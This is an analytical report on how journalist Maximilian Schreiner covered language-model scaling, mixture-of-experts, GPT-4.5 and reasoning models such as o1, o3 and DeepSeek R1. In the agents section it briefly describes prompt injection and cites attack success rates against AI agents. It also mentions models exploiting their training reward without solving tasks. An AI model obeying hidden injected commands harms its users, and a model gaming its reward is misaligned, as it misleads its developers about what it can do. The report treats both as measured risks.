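# Maximilian Schreiner's coverage of language-model scaling, reasoning models and their limits

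## Who is Maximilian Schreiner, and what has he said in his own voice?

Maximilian Schreiner is managing editor of The Decoder, an online publication about artificial intelligence that is based in Germany and appears in English and German. Much of his reporting concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has covered whether making these models larger keeps improving them, what a newer kind called reasoning models adds, and where their reasoning fails. His author page on The Decoder lists a background in philosophy and an interest in consciousness and "whether machines truly think or just pretend to".

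The Decoder belongs to DEEP CONTENT, a digital media company that has been part of the technology publisher heise medien since January 2024. Advertising, sponsored posts and readers' contributions fund The Decoder. Its *Review and ethics guidelines* commit editors to correcting errors in the article itself, with a visible note. Its slogan is "AI News Without the Hype", and what appears to be an older self-description includes the line "We don't chase hype", but these are the publication's mottos and don't show what Schreiner himself thinks.

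In *Das bringt generative KI wirklich*, slides from about January 2025 on heise's own use of AI, Scheurenbrand and Danneberg counted 240 Decoder articles and translations a month, which staff produced with an in-house AI tool. The Decoder and its sister publication MIXED together produced 458 a month with three and a half permanent editors and one freelancer, or roughly a hundred pieces per person. Schreiner's output fits that pace, with ten articles under his name in The Decoder's archive for the first five days of January 2025. A reporter working at this speed mostly passes on what other people have found. For example, one of the ten, "Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows", reports Meta's finding on tests of whether a system can track what others believe. Schreiner's decision to cover the finding does not show whether he agrees with it.

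A signed article is one that The Decoder attributes to Schreiner, either by listing it under his name in the author archive or by ending it with his author note. The Decoder's 2023 report on GPT-4's rumoured design ends with that note. His colleagues have their own notes, such as the one on The Decoder's *Matthias Bastian* page, which introduces the co-founder and publisher. An article that is not listed under Schreiner's name and does not carry his note is not evidence of his views.

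### The ideas behind the coverage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, the model goes through a very large collection of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent.

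A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how this loss falls as the model, the data or the computation grows. For computation it has the form of a power law:

loss = k · C^(−a)

C is the training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. Researchers estimate the constants k and a from completed training runs. If a = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67 after one tenfold increase, 2.38 after two and 2.12 after three. Each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times as much.

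This curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which people who expect further progress tend to use, but it flattens quickly on ordinary axes. Both charts are correct, which is one reason arguments about whether scaling "still works" are so hard to settle. Because text is partly unpredictable, fuller versions of the formula add a constant floor that no amount of computation removes. The fit also describes only the range in which researchers made it, so the line may not continue if, for example, developers run short of good text.

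A smooth fall in loss also doesn't show which abilities a larger model will have. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them ordinary, while success at a proof or a program may depend on a handful of them. A drop of 0.1 could come from better grammar, better recall of facts or better arithmetic, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the model must get every one right. At 90 percent reliability per step, it completes the whole task 12 percent of the time, at 95 percent reliability 36 percent, and at 99 percent reliability 82 percent. A modest, steady improvement per step then looks like a sudden new ability. Someone who knows only the loss can't predict where a given task will fall in this range.

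Developers therefore compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. A benchmark measures something closer to what users want than the loss does, but it covers only the tasks in the set, and a developer can train a model specifically for those tasks.

A model can also use more computation while it works on a question, which is called test-time compute. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write more before it commits to an answer, since each additional token takes another pass through the network. The intermediate steps it writes are its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced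 o1 in these terms. In a short item on o1's usage limits, in The Decoder's *Maximilian Schreiner* archive, Schreiner reported OpenAI's view that this approach opened a new way to scale AI and noted that o1 was "not generally better than GPT-4o on every task".

### General statements on AI progress

Outside single news stories, Schreiner has said little about AI progress in general. On the German-language podcast *DEEP MINDS*, "Max and Matthias", evidently Schreiner and Bastian, interview experts, according to PodcastAI's listing. Its episodes from November 2022 to August 2023 cover regulation, the German company Aleph Alpha, military uses and robotics, and their titles are neither sceptical nor optimistic.

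That leaves three long reports from 2026 in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar* series, which is also sold to subscribers as "AI Radar". The series archive names Schreiner as the author of all three, dated 2 February, 31 March and 8 June. He writes as "we", for the editorial team, so these are house views that he wrote and signed, and some sentences may owe more to his colleagues than to him. No signed editorial, talk or interview by him on the subject has turned up in English or German. None of the three reports discusses whether machines think, the question in his author note. Each ends with baseline, acceleration and slowdown scenarios and a judgement about which is most likely, without probabilities.

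The February report, The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, is about agents, which are language models that plan their own steps and use tools such as web search or program code. Schreiner is optimistic about what models can already do but sceptical about leaving them to work alone. He disagreed with the many commentators who, at the end of 2025, had written off the "year of AI agents" as a failure: "The revolution happened, it was just quieter than anyone expected." He argued that no single agent product had taken off because developers had trained the ability into their ordinary models. He pointed to a demonstration in which OpenAI's o3 analysed an image. Without a human laying out the steps, the model identified the contents, searched the web, wrote code to enlarge a detail, searched again and then answered.

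He attributed such gains to longer reinforcement learning during training and more thinking time while answering. He relied on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the claim that reinforcement learning, more than larger models, drove the progress of 2025. He also cited results from programming contests. An OpenAI system placed sixth against 330 human participants at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a university contest, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, while the best human team solved eleven. Schreiner added that the systems competed in separate tracks and combined several models, and he treated the results as peak performance under controlled conditions that differ from everyday coding.

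His scepticism was about reliability. He wrote that a model that fails one time in ten is unusable for critical processes, and the arithmetic of the twenty-step task shows why that matters more as tasks get longer. He is less careful with the figures he uses to show where the limit lies. The report's text cites a figure of about 50 minutes of expert human work from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, but a caption gives five hours or more for Claude Opus 4.5. At the seven-month doubling time Schreiner also cites, those two figures are about a year and a half of progress apart. His statement that success rates drop drastically on tasks of several hours fits the older figure much better than the newer one.

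The security evidence is firmer. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material that the model reads, and the model cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions. Schreiner cited a 2025 exercise in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on AI agents. More than 62,000 attacks, about 3 percent, succeeded, including at least one against every agent. He also cited Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.5, a success rate of roughly 30 percent for attackers who had ten attempts, and called that unacceptable for critical applications.

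Schreiner also asked whether adding more agents helps, drawing on 180 experiments by Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT. Several agents beat the best single agent by about 80 percent on a financial research task that splits into independent parts. On planning tasks, where each action changes the situation for the next, they did 40 to 70 percent worse. When a single agent already succeeded more than roughly 45 percent of the time, the overhead of coordination often outweighed its benefits. Schreiner then applied these findings to two browser projects. The code-editor company Cursor had up to 2,000 agents write a web browser over nearly a week, and a developer responded by building a much smaller one with a single agent in three days. This is a large extrapolation, as the 180 experiments used no more than nine agents, and he conceded that the two browsers are not directly comparable.

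He forecast that the baseline was most likely, "with a tendency toward acceleration in the code domain". In the baseline, companies accept that models are unreliable and control them with software that runs their tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps records between sessions. Code is the exception because automated tests can check whether a program works, which gives reinforcement learning a clear reward. In the slowdown scenario, reinforcement learning fails because models learn to exploit the reward without solving the task or cannot apply what they learned to new situations. He concluded, "Fully autonomous digital colleagues remain a vision for now".

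In March, writing about productivity in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, Schreiner was more sceptical, though about AI's effect on the economy and not the technology itself. He accepted that AI speeds up individual tasks. Customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues an hour, and programmers with GitHub Copilot finished one well-defined task 55.8 percent faster. But he doubted that such gains add up across the economy. In survey data from the St. Louis Fed, people who use generative AI saved 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 1.4 percent of all hours across the workforce. A Danish study that linked surveys to administrative records found no effect on earnings or hours two years after chatbots arrived, and largely ruled out effects above 2 percent.

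In the same report, he made his most direct general comment on benchmarks, writing that most of them mainly show how a system performs in a curated test and that AI companies quickly target new ones through focused training. He also wrote that long, open-ended work was still hard in March 2026, citing success rates of 24 percent on APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 11 percent on FeatureBench, which tests building complete features in real codebases. His first point weakens this evidence a little, because if companies can train for any benchmark, a low score may only mean that they haven't trained for that one yet.

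Schreiner did update his coverage when the evidence changed. METR reported in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent slower with AI on familiar tasks. It revised this in February 2026, when newer data pointed towards a speed-up. Schreiner reported the two results together and explained that even the new data were unreliable, because the developers who gain most from AI are the least willing to join a control group that has to work without it.

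His baseline forecast, which he called "by far the most likely", was economy-wide gains of a few tenths of a percentage point a year while organisations slowly change how they work. He expected the gap between capability and measured productivity to persist however capable the next models turned out to be, so the forecast could hold even if models improved very quickly. He based it partly on The Decoder's work helping companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland adopt AI. That is first-hand experience, but it also gives the publisher a commercial interest in the view that companies need help reorganising.

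The June report, The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3*, is about cost and is neither sceptical nor optimistic about progress. Schreiner argued that flat-rate subscriptions worked because people type slowly, take breaks and go home. An agent keeps reading files, calling tools and retrying for hours, using tokens throughout. The price per token is a poor predictor of the total bill, since a cheap model that needs many attempts can cost more than an expensive one that needs few. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens at the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 87 cents, but he pointed out that a useful comparison also requires knowing how many tokens each needs for the job.

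He warned against "tokenmaxxing", the habit of treating heavy AI use as proof of value. An agent that spends two hours getting a task wrong uses more tokens than one that gets it right in five minutes. This qualifies the February report's claim that more thinking time often means better results. The extra computation costs money, and someone still has to check whether it improved the result. He gave the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, while its chief operating officer questioned whether the spending led to more features that customers could use.

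Schreiner again thought the baseline most likely, with usage-based pricing spreading and companies slowly learning to manage it. He argued against fast acceleration because companies had not yet learned to do this. He also thought a real slowdown unlikely, since providers were under pressure to earn back their investments and the early evidence of benefits in software development was too strong.

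## What has he reported about whether larger models still pay off?

Schreiner wrote most directly about model size in a signed article for The Decoder in June 2023. It covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March without disclosing its design. He reported a claim by George Hotz, founder of the self-driving start-up Comma.ai, that GPT-4 linked eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. OpenAI had not commented, but Schreiner judged the rumour credible because other AI experts thought it very likely true. Their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because they may all have been repeating one rumour. *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), a later copy of the article in The Decoder, includes a post by Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch. Chintala wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed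 that people were passing such information around in private.

In July Schreiner added figures from a leaked report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to the report, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, more than ten times the size of GPT-3. It had 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each and used two of them at a time. OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. Schreiner wrote that the report confirmed most of the earlier information. The total size did match, since 16 × 111 billion is close to the earlier 8 × 220 billion, but he did not comment on the doubling in the reported number of experts.

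### What a mixture of experts saves

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, many layers contain several parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small gating network that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. With two experts in use, this is

output = g₁ · E₁(x) + g₂ · E₂(x)

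where x is the model's internal representation of the token, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts, and g₁ and g₂ are the weights from the gating network. The model can therefore store far more than it computes with at any one moment.

Schreiner described the experts as different models that make a decision together. He suggested that separate teams could have worked on separate parts, which would explain how OpenAI developed GPT-4's image abilities independently of the product it was already selling. This is doubtful, because developers normally train the experts and the gating network together. A simpler explanation, based on the July figures, is that OpenAI added a separate vision component and trained it with about 2 trillion more tokens.

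The leaked numbers are enough to estimate the training computation. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the output and four to work out how the parameter should change. For the two active experts, that gives

6 × (2 × 111 billion) × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

This estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the parameters that all tokens share. If all 1.8 trillion parameters had been active, training would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about eight times the estimate. At the same price per operation, the $63 million run would have cost about $510 million.

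The estimate fits The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*, which covers a study by the research organisation Epoch AI. The study considered training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. This is only a weak check, because Epoch AI may have relied on the same leak. Schreiner later reported in The Decoder that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had indicated a cost of over $100 million. He and the leak could both be right, since the leaked figure covers the computing for a single training run and Altman's covers development as a whole.

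A mixture of experts saves less once people are using the model. GPT-4's two active experts hold about 1.3 times as many parameters as Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but GPT-4 costs three times as much to run, according to the leaked report. All 1.8 trillion parameters have to be kept in memory, even though most are unused for any given token. OpenAI reportedly needed clusters of 128 graphics chips to run the model and could not use their full capacity.

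Schreiner concluded that open-source developers could now try to copy the mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, because the idea was nearly 30 years old and Google had already used it in a language model, the Switch Transformer. Open versions followed fairly quickly, with the French company Mistral releasing Mixtral in December 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 arriving a year later. Schreiner also suggested that, given good data and enough computing power, GPT-4 might mark "how far the MoE architecture can go". This is the article's only judgement on scaling, and it could be either praise for the design or a hint that GPT-4 was already close to the design's limit.

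### The supply of text

The same figures show that "larger models" is a slightly misleading description of the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because most of the extra computation went into training on more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which works out at 3.2 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4's training took about 55 times as many. Active parameters account for a factor of only 1.3, and additional text accounts for the other factor of 43. Size still mattered, because the inactive experts also add to what a model can store.

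Research at DeepMind had pointed developers in this direction. The Decoder's *Deepmind Chinchilla*, which names no author, compares two DeepMind models trained with about the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (the article mistakenly gives 1.3 trillion). Chinchilla did better on almost every language task. DeepMind's researchers estimated that Google's PaLM, then the largest language model at 540 billion parameters, would need more than ten trillion tokens to reach its potential, over ten times the largest training set of the time. If the leak is right, OpenAI was training on that much data within about a year, although the 13 trillion tokens may include repeated text.

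In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to reach that limit between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The stock is about 23 times GPT-4's reported training set. Under the Chinchilla results, model and data should grow in equal proportion, so 23 times the data goes with 23 times the parameters and about 530 times the computation. That left a lot of room above GPT-4 in 2023, but not enough for the run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI considered. At GPT-4's ratio of text to active parameters, that run would take about 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly five times the stock.

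Epoch AI nevertheless thought such a run would probably be possible by 2030, and expected electricity to become the first limit, followed by chip production. Its forecast depends on developers making up the difference with synthetic text, which other models write, or with material such as images and video. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was more pessimistic. In a December 2024 talk covered in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said it had already run out. He also expected synthetic data to be part of what came next.

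Improving the quality of training text can partly substitute for adding more of it. The Decoder's *Microsoft's tiny Phi-1 language model shows how important data quality is* describes a small programming model that beat much larger ones after training on textbook-quality material. GPT-3.5 wrote some of that material, with many errors, but Phi-1 still learned to write correct code. No signed article by Schreiner on the data shortage has turned up.

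### The Orion report

The Decoder's strongest claim about a slowdown came in November 2024, when *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened by stating that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". The article doesn't carry Schreiner's name or author note, so it isn't evidence of what he thought. Orion was OpenAI's code name for a possible successor to GPT-4. The company had confirmed in October that it would not release Orion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024).

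The claim rested mainly on unnamed OpenAI employees, who were in a position to know and had spoken to the news site The Information. They said that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, that it was better at language but not consistently better at programming, and that it might cost more to run. But a smaller gain contradicts the scaling laws only if computation grew by as large a factor as before, and The Decoder gave no figure for Orion's. With an exponent of 0.05, the laws predict that 55 times the computation lowers the loss by 18 percent, while ten times lowers it by only 11 percent.

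The employees' disappointment is still some evidence against further scaling. Wolfe explains in *Scaling Laws for LLMs* that developers use scaling laws to predict the results of expensive training runs before paying for them. OpenAI therefore probably had a forecast for Orion, and if Orion's loss had missed it, that would be serious evidence. But the employees were comparing quality, which can disappoint even when the loss falls as predicted, particularly in programming, since most web text contains no code.

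OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a lack of good data, and The Decoder added that developers had already used most public text. That goes further than the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, who did not expect the stock to run out before 2026. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on synthetic text from GPT-4 and its reasoning model o1, and one employee warned that Orion could end up resembling those older models. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this had already happened and that Google was disappointed with synthetic data too. It also relies on anonymous employees, so it may not be independent confirmation.

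The Decoder also published a chart of scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The scores of different models had converged since 2023, which The Decoder described in the caption as a sign of a "temporary performance ceiling". But scores also converge when models get close to the highest score a test allows, so the chart can't show whether the models had stopped improving. GPT-4 already answered about 86 percent of the questions correctly at its release, and faulty questions put the practical maximum below 100 percent. Halving a model's errors adds 20 points to a score of 60 percent but only 7 to a score of 86 percent.

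Harder tests have since shown how much models could still improve. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, and its *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* lists 129 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in the month of the Orion report. That version ranked sixth at the time, and the best model now scores 173. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the same GPT-4o scored 0 percent and the best model has reached 96 percent. These gains fit the word "temporary" in The Decoder's caption, but they don't settle what larger models contributed, because the newer systems also benefit from reinforcement learning and from more computation while they answer.

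The last piece of evidence was that open models had caught up with expensive proprietary ones over 18 months. The Decoder argued that this would be unlikely if the big companies could still turn their investments into better models. Another explanation is that training on a strong model's output costs much less than building a strong model. In *Orca* (2023), researchers trained a small model on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and found that it kept 85 percent of GPT-4's quality on open-ended questions. That percentage is hard to interpret because GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, and its answers came first in this comparison, so that bias worked against the small model.

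Microsoft's Phi-4 is a clearer case. This open model has only 14 billion parameters, and Epoch AI gives it the same score as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Microsoft trained it partly on answers from GPT-4o and other models, and used GPT-4o to rate those answers. Still, followers can close a gap only while they improve faster than the leaders. The Decoder had good reason to think that the leading models on sale in 2024 were advancing slowly, but this did not show that larger models had stopped paying off.

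Heise, which owns The Decoder, drew a similar conclusion from the same leak in *The end of scaling*. SemiAnalysis, the source of the GPT-4 figures, disagreed with that reading a month later. In its *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) accused commentators of seizing on any pessimistic story they could find, and put "failures" in quotation marks when they discussed Orion and Anthropic's delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. SemiAnalysis has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells research on the chip industry, but its complaint that evaluations were broken fits the problem with MMLU.

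### GPT-4.5 and the evidence since

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its technical paper called it "not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted the line within hours. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to them. OpenAI ended developer access in July 2025 and scheduled the model's removal from ChatGPT for June 2026.

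So the employees had been right about the running cost, and OpenAI's own description suggests they were also right about the modest gains. As a product, GPT-4.5 did not justify its size, but outsiders can't tell whether it fell short of the scaling law without knowing its size and training computation. Fortune called it the end of an era for OpenAI, whose next models would not rely on pre-training in the same way. But reasoning models still begin with pre-training, so they benefit from any improvement at that stage.

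Google provided the best evidence that such improvements were still available. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its researchers said they had made progress in pre-training as well as in the later stages. Kahn (2025) wrote that this surprised people who thought AI companies had largely exhausted the gains from pre-training. Google was describing its own product, and better pre-training does not require a larger model, as Chinchilla showed. But its account counts against a general ceiling, an idea The Decoder had supported partly with reports that Gemini 2.0 was missing internal targets.

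Companies have kept buying computing power because they assume it will pay off. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicted that growth in training computation, data and investment could continue until 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. By October 2026, new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Some of that capacity serves users or runs reinforcement learning, so the total is a poor measure of how much is going into larger models.

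In his clearest signed statement on this question, which he took from Karpathy in February 2026, Schreiner ranks reinforcement learning above larger models as a source of recent progress. That ranking is compatible with Google's gains from pre-training and much more cautious than the unsigned article, which refers to a ceiling.

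## What has he reported about reasoning models?

Schreiner's signed news items on reasoning models are short and mostly pass on company announcements. Two of them concern o1, which OpenAI released in preview form in September 2024. In *OpenAI boosts usage limits for o1 AI model*, Schreiner reported that paying subscribers could send o1-preview 50 messages a week instead of 30, and the smaller o1-mini 50 a day instead of 50 a week. He also wrote, without attribution, that o1 wasn't better at everything, which was OpenAI's position too.

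Schreiner wrote in *OpenAI rolls out the o1-mini reasoning model for the free variant* that OpenAI was starting to give o1-mini to people without a subscription. He said, in his own voice, that it nearly matched the full o1 in maths and programming. OpenAI's scores support him. On AIME, an American school mathematics competition, o1-mini solved 70.0 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74.4 percent. But OpenAI hadn't yet released the full o1, so nobody outside the company could check the comparison. The roll-out seems to have been a test that OpenAI didn't extend, because OpenAI (2025) described its later o3-mini as the first reasoning model available to free users.

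### OpenAI's claim for o1

The longest account of the launch is The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers*, which has no byline or author note linking it to Schreiner. His two items share some of its wording, but a colleague could have written that wording.

Its main claim came from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1. He said the model did better on reasoning tasks the longer it thought, and that this opened a second dimension of scaling: "We're no longer bottlenecked by pretraining." A developer who could not afford a larger model or find enough text to train one could instead use more computation on each answer. Two months later, the Orion report made that alternative look more important.

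OpenAI's own chart showed diminishing returns like those of pre-training, since the AIME score rose in a roughly straight line only on a logarithmic axis. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a statement from OpenAI that was more cautious than Brown's announcement. OpenAI wrote that the constraints on this kind of scaling differed substantially from those on pre-training and that it was still investigating them.

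Brown acknowledged that many tasks need no reasoning and that o1-preview sometimes failed at tic-tac-toe. Human raters preferred GPT-4o's writing and editing. The Decoder reported that o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens and GPT-4o $15. OpenAI bills the chain of thought as output even though users can't read it. If o1-preview uses 10,000 output tokens on a question that GPT-4o answers in 500, its answer costs $0.60 and GPT-4o's costs $0.0075.

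The reasoning model is then 80 times as expensive, because each token costs four times as much and its output is twenty times as long. This helps explain the limits in Schreiner's first item. Fifty answers of that length a week would cost $30 at these prices, while a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month.

The Decoder later added an assessment by Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia. Fan argued that many of a model's parameters store facts, so a small "reasoning core" that looks facts up with tools might need much less pre-training. He also expected o1 to produce its own training data, since each correct answer comes with a record of the steps that led to it. He warned that real problems, unlike academic tests, often lack a clear rule for success or for when to stop searching.

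### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept its training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, along with R1, a reasoning model anyone could download. In September, the journal Nature published a version of this work, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), with a long supplement that compares the method with an older one.

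DeepSeek started from the pre-trained version of its V3 model and first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program scored them by a fixed rule. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known solution, and in programming it ran the code against tests. DeepSeek also rewarded answers that kept the chain of thought separate from the final answer, but it did not grade the individual steps.

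The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answer and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. A correct answer changes the model more when correct answers are rare in the group. If three of the four had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only +0.58.

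If all four answers fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Very hard questions are nearly useless for training because a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts 85 percent of the time.

The method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually uses a second network to predict the reward. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* explains that GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. Both methods limit how much one update can change the model. GRPO's weakness is that it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces mistaken steps along with good ones when a chain happens to end correctly.

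R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training, according to DeepSeek's first paper, and its chains of thought grew much longer even though no one required this. But the newsletter The Batch noted in *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* that the model tended to mix languages and produce unreadable text.

DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, it had the resulting model generate many answers, kept about 600,000 good reasoning examples, and fine-tuned V3 again on these and about 200,000 examples of other tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning. The third stage is close to Fan's prediction that o1's successful answers would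 become training data.

In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks. It scored 79.8 percent on AIME against o1's 79.2, a lead of less than one of that year's 30 problems. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, it scored 97.3 against 96.4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5 against o1's 75.7. By these scores, DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 four months after the preview. The price difference was much larger. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* put R1 at 90 to 95 percent cheaper, which would bring the 60-cent answer down to between 3 and 6 cents.

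Schreiner's signed contribution on R1 is a short item in The Decoder from September 2025 about the training cost reported in the Nature paper. DeepSeek put that cost at $294,000, equivalent to about twelve days on 512 Nvidia H800 chips at its assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour. Schreiner wrote that the model had cost "only" this much, but added that the figure left out the much larger cost of V3, for which estimates ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. This caveat matters more than the $294,000 figure because R1 could not have existed without V3. DeepSeek's own figure for V3's final training run was about $5.6 million, which is below that range but still 19 times the cost of R1's reinforcement learning.

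He also reported that DeepSeek had admitted using A100 chips to prepare a smaller prototype, after US officials had suspected the company of holding H100s without authorisation. He did not discuss how the training worked or whether R1's scores were reliable.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total cost, developers had room to do much more of it, and OpenAI did so with o3, previewed in December 2024. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, another article without a named author, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 mainly to the extra reinforcement learning. o3 solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from about 2 percent for earlier models. The Decoder also reported Karpathy's objection that the method works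 best where a program can check the answer, and that o1 was no better than GPT-4o at tasks such as writing and summarising.

The o3 model that OpenAI released was weaker than the preview. On ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, the preview had scored 76 percent with low computation and 88 percent with high. The released model scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI said the released model was smaller, used less computation and, unlike the preview, had not been trained directly on the benchmark's data. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the preview's scores.

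In April 2025, Bastian reported in The Decoder on a study by researchers led by Yang Yue at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue concluded that the training doesn't enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

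An example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 10 to 45 percent. With 50 attempts at each, the untrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

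The finding is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce a correct answer that the model has already produced at least once. This limit isn't strict, because what a model learns from easier problems may lead to its first correct answer on a harder one, which training can then reinforce. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the study's models had trained only on two narrow sets of maths problems, and Yue agreed that commercial models go through further kinds of training. A practical objection is that a model can solve a problem in Yue's sense by finding the right answer once in a million attempts, and nobody would pay for that many.

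### Returns to longer thinking

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used the charts OpenAI had published with o1 to compare the effects of adding computation to reinforcement learning and to thinking time. A given gain on AIME took about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning as in thinking time, so 100 times as much thinking improved the score about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching a model to make good use of a longer chain of thought, and that users then pay for the extra length with every question.

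His comparison rests largely on one model and one test. It also sets a one-time training cost against a cost that recurs with each answer, so a heavily used model can justify a lot of inefficient training. But the argument does identify a limit, because reinforcement learning gets more expensive to scale as it catches up with pre-training. R1's reinforcement learning cost about a twentieth as much as V3's training run. Spending ten times as much on it would have raised the combined cost by less than half, while the next tenfold increase would have roughly quadrupled it. Reinforcement learning was still cheap to scale, which may be why it could drive so much of the progress of 2025, as Schreiner wrote with reference to Karpathy.

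More thinking doesn't always help either. In its article on the released o3, The Decoder concluded that higher reasoning effort often only raises the cost. That is too strong for the figures it printed, which show that the benefit depended on whether the model was capable of solving the problem. Going from low to medium effort added 12 points to o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 and doubled the score of the smaller o4-mini from 21 to 42 percent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, o3's score rose only from 1.9 to 2.9 percent, while the cost per task rose from $1.22 to $2.52. At high effort, both models left so many tasks unfinished that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave them no official score.

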